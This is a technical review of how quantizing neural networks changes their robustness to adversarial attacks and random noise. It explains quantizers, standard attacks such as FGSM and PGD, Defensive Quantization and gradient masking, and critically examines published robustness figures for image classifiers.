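# Robustness of quantized neural networks to adversarial and noise perturbations, and the case for random precision

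## Quantization, perturbations and the measurement of robustness

Quantization replaces the numbers inside a neural network with the nearest values on a coarse grid. These numbers include weights, which training fixes, and activations, the intermediate results that the network computes for each input. Most networks are trained with 16 or 32 bits per number, but many phones, cameras and cars lack the resources to run them at that precision. In *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) report that moving from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

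An attacker can make a neural network misclassify an image through an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to see. Rounding alters the function that a network computes, so it also alters the network's response to adversarial perturbations and to random noise. In some published results, coarsely quantized networks resist attacks better than their 32-bit originals, and in others they do worse. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposes drawing the number of bits at random for every prediction, so that an attacker cannot be sure which version of the network will receive the input.

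### The uniform quantizer

The most common quantizer has evenly spaced levels and three parameters: the bit-width or precision b, the step size s, and the zero-point z, an integer that marks where real zero falls on the grid. It turns a number x into an integer k, and k back into a real number q(x):

k = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

q(x) = s · (k − z)

The clamp sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 2^b − 1 to 2^b − 1, so b bits give at most 2^b levels. The clipping range is the interval from the lowest level to the highest, and the step size is s = (highest − lowest) / (2^b − 1).

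With 2 bits on the range 0 to 1, z = 0, s = 1/3, and the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A value of 0.40 is 1.2 steps from zero, which rounds to 1 step, so it becomes 1/3. A value of 0.52 is 1.56 steps from zero, so it becomes 2/3. A value of 1.30 is outside the range and is clipped to 1. With 8 bits on the same range, the step shrinks to 1/255, and 0.52 changes by less than 0.002.

Inside the clipping range, the rounding error is at most half a step. Outside it, the clipping error has no upper limit. A wider range clips less but makes every step coarser, and the choice of range can greatly affect accuracy. Nagel and colleagues took ResNet18, an image classifier that scores 69.68% on the ImageNet photograph benchmark, and rounded only its activations to 4 bits. Accuracy fell to 18.82% with a range wide enough to cover every value, but to only 59.07% with ranges fitted to minimize the error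 (squared error in most layers, cross-entropy in the last). Accuracy also depends on how many weights share one step size. MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, scored 0.12% at 8 bits with one range per weight tensor and 70.65% with a separate range for each output channel. A full description of a quantized network therefore includes how its ranges were set and which weights share a range, as well as its bit width.

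Robustness papers often use a variant of this grid. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) rounds activations exactly as in the example above, but it maps the weights into the range 0 to 1 with a tanh function, rounds them there, and rescales the result to the range −1 to 1. At 2 bits the possible weights are then −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, so no weight can be zero.

### Before or during training

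Weights stay the same from one prediction to the next, so an engineer can round them once. Activations depend on the input, so the hardware has to round them during every prediction, and choosing their range usually takes a few batches of sample data. The shorthand W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The distinction matters to an attacker because a network with only its weights rounded still responds continuously to its input, while rounding the activations introduces step functions between the input and the output.

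Post-training quantization rounds the values in a trained network without retraining it. At 8 bits this often reduces accuracy very little (ResNet50 went from 76.07% to 75.87% in tests by Nagel and colleagues), but with both weights and activations at 4 bits, ResNet18 dropped to 9.62%. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding during training, in the forward pass (the computation from input to output), so that the network adapts to the rounding errors. It raised the accuracy of the same 4-bit network to 68.41%.

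*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the training program keeps a full-precision master copy of every weight, computes the output with rounded copies, and applies its corrections to the master. Without the master copy, rounding would erase small corrections. On the 2-bit grid, for example, 0.49 and 0.495 both round to 1/3. With a master copy, a weight that starts at 0.49 passes 0.5 after three corrections of 0.005, and its rounded copy changes to 2/3.

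Training needs gradients, that is, the slope of the loss (the measure of error) with respect to each weight, and rounding has no useful slope. Move 0.40 to 0.41 in the 2-bit example and the output remains 1/3, so the derivative is zero. At 0.5, where the output jumps, there is no derivative at all. The standard way out is the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as the identity when gradients flow backward:

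∂q(x)/∂x ≈ 1 if x lies inside the clipping range, and 0 otherwise

The forward pass still uses 1/3, but the backward pass proceeds as though 0.40 had not been rounded. *StableQAT* (2026) attributes biased and unstable updates to this mismatch, especially at very low bit-widths. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) mentions weights that oscillate around a rounding boundary, though it conjectures that the estimator is good enough for a wide variety of networks.

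Attackers have the same problem, because most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and must propagate it back through every rounded activation. A poor substitute gradient can make an attack fail against a network that is not robust, an effect known as gradient masking.

### Integer and floating-point formats

Integer formats such as INT8 use the uniform quantizer. The hardware computes with the integers k and applies the step size afterward. Floating-point formats divide their bits into a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent sets the scale and the fraction sets the position within it, so the gaps between neighboring values grow with the size of the number.

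| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | about 0.001 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 0.008 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| INT8 | none (256 integer levels) | the step size s | the top of the clipping range |

FP32 is the usual baseline, and "full precision" means FP32 from here on. FP16 and BF16 split the same 16 bits differently: BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but has lower resolution. Between 0.5 and 1, adjacent BF16 values are 1/256 apart, almost the same spacing as an 8-bit integer grid on the range 0 to 1. Near zero, BF16 is far finer than that grid.

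### Attacks and the budget epsilon

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. For an input x that the network classifies correctly, a second input z is adversarial if the network puts it in a different class, z is a valid input, and the distance between x and z is at most a budget ε. The usual distance is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel.

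For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white, it is often 0.3. If the pixels themselves are quantized on the grids above, the CIFAR-10 budget is eight steps at 8 bits, about one step at 5 bits and less than a tenth of a step at 2 bits.

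*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x once, then moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇L). This is exactly the most damaging perturbation for a linear model such as logistic regression, but only a rough approximation of it for a deep network.

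Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the guess in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here θ is the weights, y the correct label, α the size of one step, and Π the projection that clips the result to within ε of the original image. The attack usually begins at a random point within ε of that image. PGD-20 takes 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 brightness levels and an ε of 8 levels.

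The best-known attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) searches for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network choose the attacker's target class. It minimizes ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The function f compares the logits, the raw class scores, and stops falling once the target class is ahead by a chosen margin. An L∞ version holds every pixel change under a threshold and repeatedly lowers that threshold, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) explain in *Feature Squeezing*. In results tables, "CW" often refers to a different attack. Mądry and colleagues, for example, use the label for PGD within a fixed budget, with the Carlini-Wagner loss in place of the usual one.

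AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks that are meant to fail for different reasons, and it has no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, is another gradient-based attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

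### Adversarial training and the attacker's knowledge

The defense that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimax problem:

minimize over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max{ L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it, using 7 steps in their CIFAR-10 runs. A poor approximation can leave the network vulnerable to stronger attacks. In tests by Sen and colleagues, an MNIST network trained against FGSM kept 76.56% accuracy under FGSM but 0.39% under PGD. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, from 95.2% to 87.3% for a wide CIFAR-10 network.

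Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target. Many papers, including that of Mądry and colleagues, call this "black-box" too. With quantization, the other model can be the same network at a different precision. For example, someone might download the FP32 weights and use them to attack a device that runs the network at 4 bits. With random precision, the natural white-box assumption is that the attacker knows the weights and the list of possible precisions, but not which one will be drawn.

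How much this matters is plain from a single CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues, at a budget of 8 brightness levels:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

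The weights are the same in every row, and the score varies by 40 points depending on who attacks and how.

### Random noise

An adversarial perturbation is the most damaging change within a size limit. Random noise of the same size is much weaker, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a single linear unit. Suppose the unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. Changing each input by ε, with the same sign as its weight, shifts the output by εmn because all the changes add up. Changes of ±ε with random signs mostly cancel, so their average effect is zero, and their typical effect is about εm√n if the weights are similar in size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so for a unit that takes the whole image as input, the worst-case effect is about 55 times the typical effect of random noise.

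Training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, and 17.9% after adversarial training with a larger network. Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker, although it may be what matters for a device in a noisy environment.

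Noise can enter a network in three places. The input can contain noise, such as grain from a camera sensor or hiss from a microphone. The computation can add noise, for instance on analog chips that sum electrical currents with slightly different results each time. The stored weights can also change when a memory cell flips a bit. The damage from a flipped bit depends on its position. In an 8-bit integer weight, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by one step, and flipping the highest changes it by 128.

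Engineers also call rounding error "quantization noise", which is a little misleading because the error of a fixed quantizer is deterministic. The same input always produces the same error, and an attacker who knows the grid can compute it.

### Reading a robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on the quantity of interest, the share of inputs for which no adversarial perturbation exists within the budget. Each successful attack produces a counterexample that can be checked, but failure doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists, because the attack may have missed it. A stronger attack can therefore lower the figure.

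Published evaluations often overstate robust accuracy by a large margin. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models from 35 papers, and for all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. For 13 of them, it fell by more than 10%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

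The claim that quantization helps robustness means little without a baseline, a training method and an attack. Sen and colleagues attacked MNIST networks of various precisions with FGSM and found that networks with fewer bits were clearly more accurate under attack. Fu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with PGD-20 and a Carlini-Wagner variant, generating each attack at the precision the network ran at, and found that low precision notably reduced robust accuracy. These findings are compatible because the full-precision baselines differ. In the tests of Sen and colleagues, an ordinary full-precision MNIST network keeps only 0.77% accuracy under PGD, so almost any change improves it. The full-precision baselines of Fu and colleagues can fall much further, since they start at 51.2% after training against 7-step PGD and 47.1% after training with a one-step method that needs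 less compute.

The choice of attack can inflate a reported gain even when the baseline is unchanged. Sen and colleagues' main proposal is a vote among one full-precision and two low-precision networks, and their headline result for MNIST is an average improvement of 42.6 points over four attacks. Accuracy rises from 14.32% to 67.06% under FGSM, but only from 0.77% to 17.51% under PGD. An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the PGD figure is the one to compare with other defenses, though it is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

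## How rounding removes or enlarges a perturbation

Rounding can erase a small change to a number or make it much larger, depending on where the number lies between two levels of the grid. On the 2-bit grid from 0 to 1, the rounded value switches levels at the thresholds 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If a perturbation moves an activation from 0.40 to 0.45, the rounded value stays at 1/3 and the perturbation disappears. If it moves an activation from 0.48 to 0.53, the rounded value jumps from 1/3 to 2/3, so a change of 0.05 becomes a change of 0.33.

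Rounding removes a perturbation in some activations of a layer and enlarges it in others. The balance depends largely on how many activations lie close to a rounding threshold.

### The average case

Let D be the step of the grid and d a push smaller than D, and suppose an activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two thresholds. It crosses the next threshold only if it starts within d of it, which has probability d/D. If it crosses, its rounded value moves by D, and otherwise it does not move at all. So

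mean displacement = (d/D) · D = d

mean square displacement = (d/D) · D² = d · D

Rounding leaves the average displacement at d but multiplies the mean square displacement by D/d, from d² to dD. With d = 0.05 and D = 1/3, 15% of the activations cross a threshold, and the mean square rises from 0.0025 to 0.0167, a factor of about 6.7.

For a perturbation d larger than one step D, write d = mD + r, where m is a whole number and r is the remainder. The mean square of the rounded perturbation is then d² + r(D − r), so rounding adds at most D²/4. At 8 bits, a perturbation of 0.05 is 12.75 steps, and rounding adds about 0.1% of d². Rounding enlarges perturbations of this size significantly only on coarse grids.

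When activations are evenly spread, rounding never lowers the mean square of the perturbation. It can reduce noise on balance only if the activations cluster away from the rounding thresholds, which they often do. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and on the 2-bit grid an activation at zero must rise by 1/6 before its rounded value changes. Rounding therefore removes most of a 0.05 perturbation to a layer whose activations are mostly zero.

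### What an attacker gains by choosing

The average case applies to perturbations chosen without regard to the rounding thresholds. A white-box attacker can instead compute how far each activation is from its next threshold and target the activations that are close.

Suppose 100 activations, rounded in steps of 1/3, feed one linear unit with weights of +1 or −1. Their distances to the next threshold in the harmful direction are 1/300, 2/300 and so on up to 1/3, and the attacker can push them by a total of 5. Without rounding, the output changes by 5 however the attacker divides the push. With rounding, an equal push of 0.05 carries 15 activations across a threshold, which changes the output by 15 × 1/3 = 5. But if the attacker pushes only the closest activations, each just far enough to cross, 54 of them cross and the output changes by 18. When the distances are spread evenly over a rounding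 step D and the average push per activation is d, this gains the attacker a factor of about √(2D/d) over an equal push.

Real attackers have less freedom than this because each pixel affects many activations, so they cannot set the push on each activation separately. When the rounding applies to the pixels themselves, the attacker's gain disappears on average, because the L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel to ε, and changing one pixel by less does not allow a larger change to another. Some of the attacker's advantage remains in the hidden layers, because a perturbation usually pushes some activations in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, and rounding erases those pushes when they don't reach a threshold.

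### Growth from layer to layer

By the time a perturbation reaches a hidden layer, earlier layers have stretched or shrunk it. The Lipschitz constant of a function f puts a limit on the stretching. It is the smallest number k for which

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ k · ‖a − b‖ for every pair of inputs a and b

Under the L2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length), the constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the greatest factor by which it stretches any input. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of their constants. Sixteen layers with a constant of 1.2 can enlarge a perturbation up to 18 times, and sixteen with a constant of 0.9 shrink it to less than a fifth. The product is often a loose bound because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. *Divide and Conquer* (2019) mentions tighter bounds for whole networks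 but finds them unsuited to a layer-by-layer analysis of rounding error.

If rounding the weights changes a layer's matrix from W to W + ΔW, the layer turns an input change δ into Wδ + ΔWδ, so its Lipschitz constant rises by at most the Lipschitz constant of ΔW. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) and *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) both use this constant of ΔW to measure the damage from rounding, partly because it can be computed from the weights alone, without test inputs.

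Rounding the activations is harder to handle, because a rounding function has no finite Lipschitz constant. The inputs 0.499 and 0.501 are 0.002 apart, and their rounded values are 1/3 apart. A weaker bound does hold:

|q(a) − q(b)| ≤ |a − b| + D

Let e(l) be the largest change in any activation after layer l, and suppose every layer has the same quantization step D and the same Lipschitz constant k for this measure of distance. Then e(l) ≤ k · e(l−1) + D. If k = 1, a perturbation of size ε can grow to ε + L·D after L layers, but if k = 1/2, it stays below ε + 2D. Keeping every constant at or below 1 prevents exponential growth, though each rounding can still add up to one step. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) bounds the gap between a quantized network and its full-precision original with a similar sum, in which each rounded layer's error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the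 layers that follow.

### Defensive Quantization

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why quantization made CIFAR-10 classifiers less accurate under FGSM, the one-step attack, at a budget of 8 brightness levels. The result was unexpected because rounding the colors of an input image was known to weaken some attacks, and rounding the hidden activations seemed likely to help too. At 5 bits, accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged, but accuracy under attack fell by about 25 points for VGG-16 (a plain convolutional network) and 9 points for a Wide ResNet (a network with shortcut connections around its layers).

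To find out why, Lin and colleagues attacked 128 test images with budgets from 1 to 8 and recorded the activations A after the first convolutional layer of the Wide ResNet. They measured the relative distance ‖A − A'‖ / ‖A‖ between clean and attacked activations, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance at small budgets and increased it at budgets above 3. In VGG-16, the distance also grew from layer to layer, and it grew faster with fewer bits. They concluded that a perturbation starts out small enough for rounding to remove, but the layers amplify it until rounding enlarges it further. They call this the error amplification effect, a term from Liao and colleagues (2018).

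Lin and colleagues' measurement at small budgets does not match the even-spread calculation, in which rounding enlarges the smallest perturbations most relative to their size. The distribution of the activations probably explains the difference, though they did not test this explanation. The networks use ReLU6, which clips activations to the range 0 to 6, so a 3-bit grid has a step of about 0.86 and everything below about 0.43 rounds to zero. If many activations lie near zero, rounding removes small perturbations there, and only larger ones reach the first threshold.

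Their remedy is to keep the perturbation small in every layer, so that rounding removes it. They add a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. All singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1, so a layer with a nearly orthogonal matrix barely stretches any input. Computing the singular values at every training step would take too long, but the penalty requires only a matrix multiplication. The penalty equals the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ, plus a constant that depends on the shape of the matrix, so it also raises singular values below 1.

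For CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a budget of 8, Lin and colleagues report these accuracies for the Wide ResNet, in percent:

| Training | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| β = 0.0003 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| β = 0.0006 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| β = 0.001 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

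With ordinary training, the best quantized network (5 bits) is 9.1 points below the full-precision network. With the strongest penalty in the table, every quantized network beats the full-precision one, by up to 2.7 points. Training with any of the penalties also raises the 1-bit network's clean accuracy from 42.0% to over 95%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that quantization adds robustness once the penalty is in place, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. At β = 0.0003, four of the five quantized networks score below their full-precision counterpart, and at β = 0.0006 three do. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which raises the full-precision score by 9.8 points. The results support using the penalty to repair the damage from rounding much more strongly than they support using rounding as a defense.

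The penalty also controls stretching in the L2 norm, while the attack has an L∞ budget. A change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.7, so even a network that never stretches anything could change its output by that much. In *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) make a related argument about rounding errors, which also have an L∞ limit of half a step. To first order, errors of up to δ can change the loss by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. In n dimensions that sum can be √n times the gradient's L2 length, so a small L2 length guarantees little in a large network. Alizadeh and colleagues also note that the penalty treats a convolution kernel as a flat matrix, whose singular values can differ greatly from the convolution's true stretching factors.

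### How much rests on weak attacks

Every figure in the table above comes from FGSM. Lin and colleagues also ran PGD, the iterated attack, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used steps of one brightness level, with 2 steps at a budget of 2, 10 at a budget of 8 and 20 at a budget of 16. They tested Defensive Quantization with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002. The table below gives the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8, in percent. The last column gives accuracy on PGD examples transferred from a separately trained VGG-16.

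| Training | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39 | 1 | 64 |
| Ordinary, with Defensive Quantization | 53 | 4 | 50 |
| Adversarial, R+FGSM | 52 | 43 | 91 |
| Adversarial, R+FGSM, with Defensive Quantization | 63 | 50 | 92 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 46 | 44 | 83 |
| Adversarial, PGD, with Defensive Quantization | 53 | 50 | 86 |

R+FGSM is FGSM preceded by a small random step. In the first row, accuracy falls from 39% under FGSM to 1% under ten steps of PGD. The 9.1-point deficit is therefore a real difference in vulnerability to one-step attacks but not in worst-case robustness, because the full-precision network has almost none to lose. The same applies to the gains from Defensive Quantization without adversarial training, where accuracy falls from 53% under FGSM to 4% under PGD. On SVHN at the same budget, the corresponding PGD scores are 5% without Defensive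 Quantization and 10% with it.

Lin and colleagues write that their method consistently improves robustness to black-box attacks, but with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on transferred PGD examples. Accuracy fell from 64% to 50%, and from 42% to 27% at a perturbation budget of 16.

The gains on top of adversarial training are better supported, at 6 to 7 points under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 17 points on SVHN with R+FGSM training, though ten steps is still a short attack. The networks with Defensive Quantization also add both the penalty and 1-bit activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from rounding.

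An appendix to the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of rounding. Lin and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 classifiers against PGD on CIFAR-10, one at full precision and one with 2-bit ReLU6 activations, with neither penalty nor any other defense. Under white-box PGD, the full-precision network scored 50.51% and the 2-bit network 48.90%. The 2-bit network was also 4.5 points less accurate on clean images (78.97% against 83.47%), so it kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy under attack. On examples transferred from another adversarially trained network, it scored 59.44% against 65.58%. Rounding gave no benefit here, but the drop in white-box accuracy was far smaller than the 31-point gap between the ordinary Wide ResNet and its 2-bit version under FGSM.

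### The precision of early-layer features

If perturbations start small and grow, rounding should help most near the input. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tested roughly this in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They adversarially trained ResNet18 and WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of up to 12 brightness levels, then rounded the activations after a single block and left the rest at full precision. Their quantizer rounds down, replacing x with ⌊βx⌋/β, so the step is 1/β (this β is unrelated to the penalty above).

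They used two 20-step attacks. The first runs PGD on the network without the quantizer and transfers the result. The second, called BPDA, includes the quantizer and passes gradients back through it with the straight-through estimator. For the ResNet18 trained with a budget of 8 and attacked with a budget of 8, the accuracies in percent were:

| Features rounded after | Transferred PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
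| No block | 48.77 | 48.77 |
| First convolution | 51.00 | 48.74 |
| Block 1 | 49.36 | 49.28 |
| Block 2 | 49.43 | 49.33 |
| Block 3 | 49.56 | 49.58 |
| Block 4 | 48.84 | 49.56 |

Against the transferred attack, rounding after the first convolution helps most, by 2.2 points, but this gain disappears against BPDA. The pattern recurs in a network trained with a budget of only 2 and attacked with 8, where rounding after the first convolution raises accuracy from 19.37% to 24.48% under transfer but only to 20.78% under BPDA. An attacker who accounts for the thresholds undoes most of the benefit of rounding, as the example with 100 activations would suggest.

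Under the more effective attack in each row of the table, rounding improves the result by at most 0.8 points, or about 80 of the 10,000 test images, although Sridhar and colleagues conclude that it improves robustness to adaptive attacks. In the WideResNet with the same training and attack budgets, the improvement is at most 0.4 points under either attack, wherever the quantizer is placed.

These networks are sensitive to the precision of their first features. An appendix to *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports much larger changes in accuracy, in both directions, when a coarser grid is used after the first convolution. Under transferred attacks with a budget of 2, accuracy rose from 18.15% to 39.35% for a network without adversarial training, but fell from 71.01% to 62.61% for one trained with a budget of 12. The second network had already learned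 to tolerate such small perturbations, so rounding mostly removed useful information.

Sridhar and colleagues also argue that the first two layers amplify perturbations the most, because the largest weights in their 3 × 3 filters are much bigger than those in later layers. The largest weights are weak evidence of this, because when every input can change by up to ε, a filter's response depends on the sum of its absolute weights. A first-layer filter sums over only three color channels, whereas later filters sum over dozens or hundreds of channels, so smaller weights there can produce a larger response.

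### Recent tests of the amplification account

Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how errors spread through quantized networks, mostly using random noise rather than attacks. Pang and Cai (2025), in *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix*, added Gaussian noise to the inputs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked the variance of the output during training. The full-precision network became less stable as training went on, as did the networks with 4-bit activations and 4-bit or 2-bit weights. Rounding therefore cannot be the only cause of the sensitivity that Lin and colleagues describe.

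*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the effect of a perturbation grows with depth. Tarawneh added random noise to every weight matrix and to every activation entering a layer, scaled to the typical size of the values there, and measured how much the output probabilities changed per unit of noise. He calls this the amplification. In plain stacks of fully connected layers, it grew roughly as the square root of depth (the fitted exponent was 0.55). In standard trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, it stayed flat or fell slightly with depth. Among four sizes of the language model GPT-2, it fell from 7.3 at 12 layers to 3.4 at 48, although the deeper versions are also wider.

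Even the square-root growth comes mostly from errors accumulating, because a deeper network has more places where noise enters. The total of independent errors grows as the square root of their number even if no single error grows. Tarawneh also tracked actual rounding errors at 6 bits in the plain networks. An error inherited from earlier layers grew by 1% to 5% per layer after ordinary training and shrank by 2% to 4% per layer after training with quantization or noise. Over 16 layers, growth of 5% per layer roughly doubles an error.

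These results do not refute Lin and colleagues, because a layer's effect on random noise and its effect on an attack depend on different properties of the layer. If a layer has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 0.1, random noise spreads over all 100 directions and its typical size hardly changes. An attacker who finds the direction with the large singular value can enlarge a perturbation tenfold. Tarawneh did not perturb the network input, run an adversarial attack, or test a network with batch normalization, which the networks in *Defensive Quantization* use. His measurements do show that not every error grows with depth, so the amplification account has to depend on the directions that an attacker selects.

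*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) still makes the stronger claim, for language models on phones and other small devices, that the rounding error at each layer reinforces the adversarial perturbation until it flips an output that a 16-bit model would have kept. Tarawneh's measurement, the closest available, gives this little support. He checked whether the new rounding error at each layer lines up with the error inherited from earlier layers. He found no systematic alignment in the fully connected networks, and only a slight tendency for the two errors to reinforce each other in the convolutional ones. However, the inherited error in that test came from rounding, and an adversarial perturbation could behave differently.

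## Why gradient attacks can fail on quantized networks that are not robust

Most of the accuracies above come from attacks that use gradients backpropagated through the network. Quantization can make those gradients zero or point them in the wrong direction. This effect, called gradient masking, explains much of the early evidence that networks with 1-bit weights resist attack.

### Zero, biased and saturated gradients

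An attack that uses the true derivative of the rounded activations gets a gradient of zero for every pixel. FGSM and L∞ PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so its size normally doesn't affect them. But the sign of zero is zero, and the attack returns its starting point.

Attackers usually get around this with the straight-through estimator, which has its own bias. On the same 2-bit grid, an attacker might want to raise a score equal to 3 times one rounded activation minus 2 times another. Before rounding, the activations are 0.40 and 0.48, and both rise one for one with the same pixel. The estimated slope is 3 − 2 = 1, so the attack brightens the pixel. At a change of 0.05, only the second activation has crossed the threshold at 1/2, and the score falls by 0.67. At a change of 0.11, both have crossed, and the score is 0.33 above its starting value. The estimate matches the broad trend,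 but a short step in the estimated direction lowers the score.

A binarized network, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, can differ greatly from the smooth approximation used to compute its gradients. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) plots the two output scores of a small binarized network and of its approximation as one input varies. The curves differed so much that the gradient for that input was of little use.

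Large logits can also destroy the gradient, even if the network rounds no activations. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. With two classes and a gap g between the correct logit and the wrong one, the wrong class has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^g)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −p with respect to the correct logit and +p with respect to the wrong one, where p is the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. If the gap g between the logits is 110, p is about 1.7 × 10^−48. The smallest positive number in FP32 is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the computer stores p as zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. Dividing both logits by 50 reduces the gap to 2.2 and raises p to about 0.10, so the gradient is no longer zero. The division doesn't change which logit is larger, so the network classifies every image as before.

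The gradient can degrade well before the gap reaches 110. Once the gap passes about 17, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in FP32, and the correct class's part of the gradient becomes zero if computed directly. The wrong class's part stays nonzero up to a gap of about 104. Between these two values, the gradient still steers the attack toward raising the wrong logit but no longer toward lowering the correct one.

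Binarized networks are prone to large logits because their weights are large compared with full-precision weights, which are usually much smaller than 1. A unit that adds up 512 products of +1 or −1 can reach 512, and typically has a magnitude of about 23 even if the signs are random.

### The claim that binarized networks resist attack

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed robustness as a further benefit of binarization, alongside lower memory use and faster computation. They trained MNIST classifiers with a full-precision first layer and binarized hidden layers, and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.3. They also transferred FGSM examples from a substitute, a small ordinary network that they had trained to imitate the target's answers. For the largest networks, without adversarial training, the accuracies were:

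| Network | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized, with a learned scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

The binarized network looks far more robust than the full-precision one to attacks that use its own gradients, but far less robust to attacks transferred from another network. A white-box attacker can also run the transferred attack, so the binarized network's robust accuracy is at most 39%.

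The last row shows the effect of adding a scaling factor, a small number such as 0.01 that multiplies the activations in the hidden layers. The weights and activations still use 1 bit, but white-box accuracy drops from 78% to 16%, about the same as at full precision. The apparent robustness came from the scale of the numbers and had little to do with their low precision.

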